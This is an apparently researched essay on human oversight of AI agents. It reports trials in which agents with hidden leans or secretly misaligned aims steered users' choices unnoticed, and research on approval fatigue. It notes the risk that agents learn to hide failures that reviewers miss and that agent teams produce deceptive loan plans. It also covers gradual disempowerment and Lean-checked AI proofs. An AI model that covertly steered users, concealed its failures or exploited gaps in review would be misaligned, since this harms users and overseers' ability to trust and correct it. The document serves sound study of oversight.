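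Being open to good reasons also requires hearing those on both sides. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39 per cent of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Most would apparently have accepted the opposite argument just as readily if the coin had landed the other way. They may have had good reasons for choosing yield per hectare, but those reasons don't explain why they chose it over yield per dollar.

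Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, these analysts had causal power, since they could overrule the agent with a sentence. Nothing suggests that they had bad intentions. But they lacked enough epistemic access, because many didn't know what they were turning down. A reviewer could fix that by asking for the case against each choice. This problem is much easier to solve than the one doctors faced when an AI quietly stopped working.

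The trial also shows how easily whoever writes an agent's hidden instructions can influence an analysis without introducing false statements, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none. The researchers chose the leans by coin flip, but a company selling advisory services to farms could choose leans that make those services look worthwhile.

In the trial, nobody had to answer for a bad recommendation. In a real cooperative, the lead analyst would sign the report and take the blame if the programme wasted the members' money. According to KIberblick, the researchers warn that a signature counts as evidence of independent judgement, and that deferral makes it less reliable.

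### How far the trial's results apply

The 86 per cent figure comes from participants who knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience of analysis. An agronomist would probably have firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. The study used one task with synthetic data, and the agent was instructed to favour one option over the other. An agent without that instruction might present both options more often, which would presumably reduce its influence.

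IT之家 reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the study can rule out a strong protective effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and beginners.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because of the results it gives, so registering late weakens that safeguard. The 72-point effect is too large for a favourable choice of method to have created, but a different analysis could move a borderline result, such as the *p*-value of 0.069, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

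Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the same agent, Claude Code. It estimates that people made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures don't necessarily contradict the trial, because they come from a model that read each transcript and attributed every decision to the user or the agent. A transcript can't show what the user would have decided if the agent had argued for something else. The trial could find this out only by randomly varying which side the agent took. People may well formally make most planning decisions while the agent determines the outcome of many of them.

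### When one answer is worse

Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that people also fail to notice an AI's influence outside technical work, and that they follow advice even when it is bad. The first, which Requarth describes, appeared in Science Advances in March. Participants wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's. Most did not notice, and described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Warning them beforehand made no difference, and their attitudes remained shifted even after the researchers explained the bias.

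The second experiment gave AI advisers a hidden aim that worked against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the study, by Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. The worse purchases included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

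Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three advisers. One was neutral, one secretly promoted a worse option, and one did the same using established influence techniques. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

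People noticed some difference between the advisers. In financial decisions, 97.5 per cent called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8 and 78.9 per cent for the two misaligned ones. In emotional decisions, however, 86.5 per cent called one misaligned adviser helpful and 87.2 per cent said the same of the neutral one, so satisfaction was almost useless as a warning sign. The participants were choosing products and coping strategies, not doing professional work, and the researchers decided which option counted as best.

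Skill may offer more protection when work can be clearly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) observed 20 professionals using the same agent, while thinking aloud, on a data-science test from a large American company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the link between delegation and invalid solutions may exist because weaker analysts delegated more. The result is still consistent with the cooperative trial, because an expert checking for errors can catch an invalid calculation but would find no error in a defensible choice of measure.

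### Many teams with the same agent

When thousands of analysts defer to the same model, its preferences can shape a whole field. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The study's participants received a random mixture of leans, but nearly all real users would have worked with an agent that had the same leans as everyone else's.

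Suppose two teams study the cooperative separately with such an agent, and each follows it 86 per cent of the time. They will agree on any one choice about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If the choices are independent, the teams will match on all four about a third of the time, compared with 6 per cent for two teams that chose by coin flip. A ministry that commissioned both reports could mistake this agreement for confirmation, when much of it came from both teams following the same model.

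IT之家 reports that the researchers warned about such false consensus and worried that it could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. If a company's staff use a model to design the tests of its successor, the model's preferences may determine what counts as evidence of danger. In a report on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic suggested more broadly that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society.

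The coin-flip comparison exaggerates the change, because human analysts are not independent either. They read the same textbooks and copy one another's methods. Some uniformity also helps, since studies that measure productivity the same way are easier to compare. But a model's tendencies are harder to inspect than a discipline's conventions, which are usually written down and debated in public. A developer can also change a model's tendencies for every user at once, perhaps unintentionally. The 91 per cent figure comes from a single task, so other analyses may show more variety.

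### Remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but they failed in the autocomplete experiment. The paper on the cooperative trial suggests that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. It also suggests that software show decision points as the work proceeds, so that analysts know there was a choice to make. The trial did not test whether any of these proposals reduces deferral.

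Some evidence counts against asking for the user's view first. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment were no more accurate when they recorded their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer, and 60 per cent of the analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Conversely, an agent that learns the analyst's preference may simply endorse it, which would leave the analyst in control of the choice but without an independent second opinion. Requarth cites a study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did.

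Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Turner also wants analysts to be able to say how the alternatives would change their conclusions. Checking the alternatives takes much less work with an agent than it used to. Four choices with two options each give sixteen analyses, and an agent can run them all. If fifteen clear the board's threshold, it hardly matters that the analyst deferred to the agent, but if only eight do, the board needs to know that before it votes.

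This would work only for alternatives someone thought to include. If the agent also draws up the list, it can still influence the result by leaving some out. Requarth points out that a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up "thinking about different questions".

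## Anthropic as a company of people and AI agents

An analyst working with one agent can read everything it produces, but when every employee runs several agents all day, the company has to choose which output people will read. Anthropic, which makes the agent used in the farming-cooperative trial, now works this way and has published measurements of it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) argue that the company could be an early sign of how AI will change work elsewhere.

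### What the workforce study measured

The researchers, who work for Anthropic, combined employment records, logs of AI use, output counts, a staff survey, calendars, Slack activity and interviewers' scorecards with 17 interviews. Their most quoted result is that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted these hours. They included only sessions that an employee had started, added up the hours of all the helper agents running at once, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employees, they multiplied the headcount by 40 hours a week. The ratio compares the agents' running time with an assumed working week, so it would fall to four if employees worked 60 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agents did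 the work of six people for each employee, because an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

News reports disagree about when agents overtook people. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report, gives March 2026, counting both agents that run on their own and those that employees direct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, gives May. The August ratio leaves out agents that run on their own, so it understates the agents' total hours.

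### More output per person

Between December 2025 and mid-2026, commits (saved code changes) per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold. Lawyers processed more contracts and salespeople closed more deals. The company also tripled in size within a year and its revenue grew sharply, so these trends alone can't show how much AI contributed.

To isolate AI's effect, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They measured how each person's output changed, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This is similar to the difference-in-differences method in the cooperative trial. The amount of code engineers added rose sharply after adoption.

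The researchers acknowledge that nobody assigned adoption dates at random, which weakens the comparison. An engineer who moves from planning a product to building it may start using agents that month, but would have written more code even without them.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more value. Five times as many commits could mean five times as many useful features, the same features split into smaller commits, or a lot of software for managing agents. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27 per cent of their AI-assisted work without AI. That work included worthwhile extra testing, but also "nice-to-have" dashboards. Tasks that people do only because they now require less effort are probably worth less than the average task.

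To check whether the extra code was worse, the study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder. Park reports no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed the two kinds. This is reassuring, but these measures depend on someone noticing a fault. If engineers read less of the agents' code, they will find fewer of its bugs and reverse fewer changes, so weaker oversight could make the code look better. Engineers may also have given the agents easier jobs.

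Anthropic was studying itself and did not release the raw data. It also sells the agents, so even the finding that people can't keep up with them is good advertising. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing because the company was expected to list its shares soon. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had similarly noted, about an earlier study, that Anthropic gains users and investors by presenting its technology as revolutionary.

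The study gives moderately good evidence of augmentation. It has no evidence on complementarity, because no part of the company ran on agents alone.

### People as the bottleneck

Agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. One employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, supplied the phrase in the article's title. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute:

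| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading full-time would get through less than a tenth of the agents' output. Much of it doesn't need to be read, since automatic tests can check some code and managers don't read every draft their colleagues write. But someone has to pick out the part that matters, and the agents give little help with this. One engineer complained that they raise trivial requests as urgently as emergencies.

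A simple formula shows how much people hold up the work. Suppose a job used to take a person one day. Let *h* be the share of that time spent on things that still need a person, and suppose agents do the rest *s* times faster. The job now takes *h* days of human work and (1 − *h*)/*s* days of agent work, so:

speed-up = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If *h* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, the job takes 0.28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents took no time, the person's fifth of a day would remain, so the job could never be more than 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

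Running several jobs at once doesn't raise the limit. If each job takes a fifth of a day of an engineer's attention, five jobs fill the day, however fast the agents are. Any more agents would have to wait for the engineer. This need not be a waste, since an idle agent may cost very little. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The formula also shows why a company is tempted to cut the human share of the work, including review. Suppose that half of the 0.2 goes on deciding what to build and half on checking the result. If the company hands the checking to agents, *h* falls to 0.1:

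| Agents' speed | Speed-up with human review | Speed-up with review by agents | Gain from dropping human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 3.6 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times a person's | 4.8 | 9.2 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 100% |

As agents get faster, the company gains more by dropping human review. Review is also easier to cut than decisions about what to build, because the company may not notice a problem until a serious fault gets through. If it stopped making decisions about what to build, it would soon notice that it was building the wrong things.

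Human review can still be worthwhile. In the middle row, it adds about a tenth of a day to each job, or about ten days per 100 jobs. If it stops one serious fault in every 100 jobs that agents would have missed, it is worth doing when such a fault would do more damage than about ten days' work is worth. A leak of customers' records could easily do that much. But the customers would bear much of the harm, so a company that counted only its own losses might drop a review that was worth keeping.

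Anthropic's employees have responded to the bottleneck with what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, planning their tasks and building dashboards to monitor them. Bot Mutiny reports that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' time in a year, and that it was highest in infrastructure, at 29 per cent. However, the researchers estimated these shares by having an automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats with Claude. The figures exclude time spent in meetings, which rose 20 per cent for the median employee.

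Some meta-work improves oversight, such as building a dashboard that can show an engineer which of twenty agents has gone wrong, while other meta-work just lets agents go longer without asking anyone. Both reduce the time people spend on each job, so the growth of meta-work doesn't show whether people are supervising the agents better or just supervising them less.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

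The most direct evidence about supervision comes from Claude Code's permission requests. Users approved 93 per cent of them, according to *Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 Anthropic article introducing an automatic alternative. That figure alone can't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully or had stopped reading them.

Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention. An interruption can correct a mistake, but it can also add a forgotten instruction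 or stop something that was going well, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

The main measures in the workforce study don't settle this either, because they don't count the agents' errors that employees caught or show who answered for the ones they missed. A customer harmed by faulty software would presumably hold Anthropic responsible, but it is harder to say who inside the company should take the blame when an engineer had time to read only a tenth of the code.

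Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak supervision could also make later agents worse. Developers often train and judge systems by whether users approve of what they do. When a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work. Training then favours confident summaries over ones that would prompt a user to check. An agent could also learn which failures users rarely notice and limit its mistakes to those. They present this loop as a risk, citing evidence that people prefer flattering models and that some agents conceal failures, but they don't show that it has already happened with approval requests.

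Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments: users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Fewer and better decisions: the agent has fixed limits on what it may do alone, groups related changes for review, and leaves routine checks to software.
- Monitoring of the reviewers: the company tracks whether they spend less time on each approval as the work gets more complex, and plants known errors to see whether they catch them.
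- Training: people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to recognise when their attention is fading.
- Workload: breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks limit how long anyone supervises.
- Job design: reviewers have the necessary expertise, don't benefit from approving the output, and don't have targets that punish careful checking.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these, because planted errors, breaks and separate roles still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know the company is timing them can leave a page open without reading it.

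Grouping changes and automating routine checks save people's attention, which is the bottleneck, so a company has good reason to adopt them anyway. Friction uses more of that attention, and adding it would slow work most at the companies with the fastest agents. If it raises the human share of a job from 20 to 22 per cent, the whole job goes about 6 per cent slower with agents ten times as fast as a person, and about 9 per cent slower with agents a hundred times as fast.

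One compromise is to focus human review where mistakes would do the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking a person to approve an individual action only if it exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people. Supervising the other actions more loosely requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and a record of what the agents did. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, treat auditing finished work, monitoring ongoing work and steering it as separate practices, which different people can do.

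### Objections to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The distinction is fair, but they may underestimate adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently from beginners, although nobody has shown that they do it better.

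Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but they note that explanations can be wrong and that people seldom study them closely. Reading times at Anthropic support the second point. An engineer with 424 hours of unread output will gain little from a longer log, though a short, accurate summary might help a great deal.

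A third possibility is that agents will become so well aligned that nobody needs to watch them. The objection is that training on human approval can't be relied on to produce such agents if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention. This is a good argument against using approvals as the main measure of success, but a weaker one against training on tasks where a test can establish the right answer, because the test's result doesn't depend on a person staying attentive.

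Anthropic's hiring could eventually leave it with too few people experienced enough to oversee AI. In the 2025 survey, a security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. People usually gain such experience through years of junior work. But between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

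The number of juniors may still have grown. If the technical staff tripled along with the company, a fall in their share from 21 to 14 per cent would mean the number of juniors had doubled. One company can also recruit people who trained elsewhere. But Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stopped hiring beginners, it would eventually run out of senior engineers, and so of people qualified to supervise the agents.

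### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic uses its agents to build the next generation of agents, which is close to the loop Engelbart proposed in 1962. Whether this leads to transformative capability depends on how much the agents speed up research, and people have misjudged this before. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research nonprofit, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

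That trial used tools from early 2025, so its main result is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, reports that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4 per cent less. Both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. Such comparisons get harder as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

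The lesson about self-assessment is more durable. Respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey said that AI made them 50 per cent more productive. Anthropic noted METR's finding but pointed out that its own engineers tended not to give AI the kinds of task that had slowed the developers in METR's study. It also found that engineers were completing 67 per cent more code changes per day. That count doesn't depend on self-assessment, but it too measures quantity rather than value.

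Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The bottleneck formula applies here if *h* stands for everything that AI doesn't speed up. If coding took 40 per cent of a project's time and became five times faster, the project would go only about 1.5 times faster. Commits could therefore rise fivefold while research speeds up only modestly.

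Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining work will hold AI back. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

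The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had argued in a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, that research needs computing power and data as well as ideas, so a vast supply of AI researchers would soon run short of both. The disagreement depends largely on how much better researchers can do with the same computers. If good judgement about which experiments to run can replace a lot of computing power, AI that acquires it will speed up progress enormously; otherwise, the number of experiments will limit progress however clever the researchers are.

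Whether human-AI teams are a separate route to such capability depends on how much working arrangements matter and whether people keep adding something. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) offers some support for the idea that working arrangements matter. In it, people at 58 companies that use Claude said its most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. However, these accounts came from Anthropic's own customers, and similar reorganisations might also make it easier to remove people later.

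The evidence that people will keep contributing is weaker. In August 2025, more than half of the surveyed staff at Anthropic said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work. They kept design and strategy for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Within six months, the number of actions that Claude Code typically took before needing human input doubled from about 10 to 20. In January 2026, Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the workforce study, told Axios that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks, so human direction was more valuable there. By October, the study found employees turning to harder problems as soon as a new model came out. People may keep taking on harder problems for years, but only while there are some that AI can't yet handle.

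Companies like Anthropic could therefore produce transformative capability without being a lasting alternative to autonomous AI. If the AI Futures Project is right, they are mainly a way for people to build their own replacements. On Erdil's timeline, they could remain important for more than a decade, long enough for the quality of their human oversight to matter a great deal.

### Gradual disempowerment

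If companies gain by needing fewer people, the same may be true of whole economies and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, thought and cooperation. AI that supplies these more cheaply would remove that need and could weaken people's ability to steer institutions, even if no AI rebelled.

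A state that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil have less reason to do so, and some have neglected or repressed their people. If most tax came from companies run by AI, more states might have this weaker incentive. They might also no longer need people as soldiers, police or officials, who can sometimes stop an abusive government by refusing to obey it.

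Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others too. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to lobby for favorable laws, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept the change. Each company would still have good reason to keep automating, because it would lose business to competitors if it stopped. The bottleneck formula describes the same pressure within a single company.

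The outcome may not be so bad, because people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many countries they vote, own property and receive public money. But their position depends partly on younger people whose work is needed and who expect to grow old themselves. Legal rights might not protect people as well if hardly anyone's work were needed.

AI systems aligned with the people they serve could also help. Everyone might then have a capable adviser that warns them when they are losing influence and helps them organise. But good individual advice doesn't solve a problem of competition. An AI could truthfully tell each of ten company directors that automating would save their business, even if all ten would prefer that none of them automated. They would need an agreement and a way to enforce it against companies and countries that didn't join.

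A more basic objection is that being needed has often done little to protect people. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of people they treated with great cruelty. Workers gained power when they could also strike, leave or vote. The history is therefore less simple than the argument suggests, but that is little comfort, since a strike only works if the employer needs the strikers.

Anthropic's employees are in an unusually strong position for now because the agents spend most of their time waiting for them. The workforce study nevertheless describes the employees as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents", according to Bot Mutiny, and recommends that technology companies give workers shares. Shares would let employees benefit from automation even if the company no longer needed their work, but would give them influence only if the shares carried enough votes to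 change what the company did. People who worked elsewhere would get neither the benefit nor the influence.

### Teams of agents without people

As people do less of the work inside organisations, more depends on how groups of agents behave without them. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy solving business problems, and others as a software company building products. The teams met the business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical, even though every agent ran on a model trained to behave well.

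Dividing up the work may explain part of this. Suppose a company asks for a plan to raise a loan business's profits, and the plan depends on confusing borrowers about fees. A single agent designing the whole plan can see that. In a team, one agent may set a revenue target, another write the fee schedule and a third design the web page, so none of them sees the whole scheme. Human organisations fail in similar ways, which is one reason they have auditors and protect whistleblowers.

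The experiment covered only two kinds of organisation, with no employees, customers or regulators who could object, so it can't show how often real companies would behave like this. It does suggest that testing each agent separately is not enough. An employee who approves the agents' actions one at a time could also miss the problem, because the revenue target, the fee schedule and the web page might each look acceptable. To catch it, someone would have to read the finished plan as a borrower would.

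## Mathematicians working with AI provers

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof once a person or an AI has written it in a suitable language, whereas someone has to read a loan plan to notice that it works by confusing borrowers. Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case for people who have to rely on work that an AI does better than they can.

### Who did what in two discoveries

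The first discovery was faster methods for two textbook problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). In 3SUM, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In APSP, it must find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, researchers adopted the working assumptions that neither could be lowered, and used them as evidence that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

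An internal research model found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a faster way to solve such problems. It produced 16 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write, without any human input. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 800 hours to read them all.

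Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They changed its presentation and parameters, and used previously published methods instead of the model's to apply it to the two problems. They also extended it to answer queries one at a time, which let them refute three more conjectures.

The two had previously tried a similar approach using different algebraic identities and failed, so the AI's success shows augmentation. Their later work improved the result, but nobody asked the model to do that part alone, so the case can't show complementarity.

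The second discovery was a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a method this fast that relied on random choices, and a very slightly slower one that didn't. Closing that gap had been an open problem for decades. Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

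Other papers from the same month describe similar arrangements. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude found a first algorithm, and the authors simplified it and wrote the paper. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) had less mathematical input from its author, who started, stopped and redirected AI systems from two companies, made each review the other's work, and edited text that Claude had drafted. In these papers, the AI had the main ideas and people did much of the tidying up, whereas Licklider had expected people to frame the hypotheses and machines to do the routine work.

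### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from definitions, basic assumptions called axioms, or results it has already checked.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. To prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, the prover, whether a person or an AI, supposes that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and then has to produce a whole number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled. If the prover offers *k* + *m*, the kernel confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) and accepts the proof. If the prover offers *k* − *m*, the kernel rejects it. Research proofs work the same way with far more steps, and usually draw on Mathlib, a shared library of results that the kernel has already checked.

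Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof, so approval fatigue isn't a problem. Unlike a human reviewer, it stays useful as AI becomes more accurate. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, and if it rejects a sound argument because a step is missing, the AI can supply the step. Lean also avoids the difficulty Bainbridge saw in having a person check a controller that does the job better than they do, because checking a formal proof takes far less ability than finding one.

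The kernel could still have a bug, or a prover could add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper that builds on a result by an OpenAI model, guards against both risks. It relies on a formal proof instead of the text of OpenAI's manuscript, restricts which axioms the proof can use, and uses a second, independent checker.

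Formal proofs don't always cover a whole paper. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished writing their paper, an Anthropic model formalised its main theorems and all the earlier results these depend on. The list of formalised results does not include the paper's extension to single queries, or the versions of the problems that allow any real numbers. Readers who want to be sure of those parts still need to check them by hand.

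### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises the claim that a program solves 3SUM quickly, but defines a "step" so loosely that multiplying two numbers of any length counts as one. The program could then encode the whole list in a single enormous number and compute the sum of every pair with one multiplication. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be useless for real computers, which can't multiply numbers of any length in one step. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoid this by limiting the size of the numbers their model of a computer can handle in one step.

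Even a faithful formalisation may differ from the paper. The formal version of the shortest-paths theorem has an exponent of 2.99942, while the paper's theorem has 2.9995. This difference is harmless because the formal result is slightly stronger, but a weaker one would have left the published claim unproved. Aaronson has little patience with critics who use small deviations to dismiss AI proofs, but someone still has to establish that a deviation is harmless.

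Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. But it takes expertise, and people are beginning to delegate it to AI too. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions*, Claude wrote the formal proof and OpenAI's Codex checked that its statements matched the text. Using models from different companies reduces the risk that both misread the text in the same way, but doesn't eliminate it.

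The kernel's check also doesn't show whether a theorem is important. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and the new algorithm's overheads would probably cancel even that. The result is important because researchers had drawn many conclusions from the assumption it refutes. They had shown that a fast method for any of various other problems would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths, and took this as a sign that those other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that such a link is also an algorithm. Once one of the other problems turns out to be easy, the link immediately gives a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths.

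Other researchers soon built on the work. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and refuted a related hypothesis about sums of any odd number of terms greater than three. An AI's proof can evidently lead to new ideas, at least when experts have time to study and explain it.

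### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

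Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4 per cent, but that isn't the error rate, because people could not have checked the rest in a day. The kernel would have rejected the faulty argument in a complete formal proof, just as it rejects *k* − *m* in the example above. However, the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that only about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with checkable code, which leaves about 400 without it. If an expert needed a week to check each of those, the work would take nearly eight years. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that results it had not formalised might contain errors, and its estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

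Formalising the rest would remove most of the doubt about whether the proofs are valid, but it wouldn't make them easier to understand. One of the formally checked results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast algorithms can't find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, describes the paper as impossible to read without AI help. To get the precise claims about one component, Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's Astra, which gathered them from all over the text. Many of the citations seemed irrelevant. Aaronson thought that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs in the release.

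Mathematicians used to read proofs closely partly to check for errors, and they learned the ideas along the way. Lean can now do the checking, so a result can be certain before anyone has learned from it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had weeks to work on one algorithm before the public saw it. Mathematicians would need hundreds of such efforts to absorb the October release, and OpenAI's own mathematical advisers called it "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

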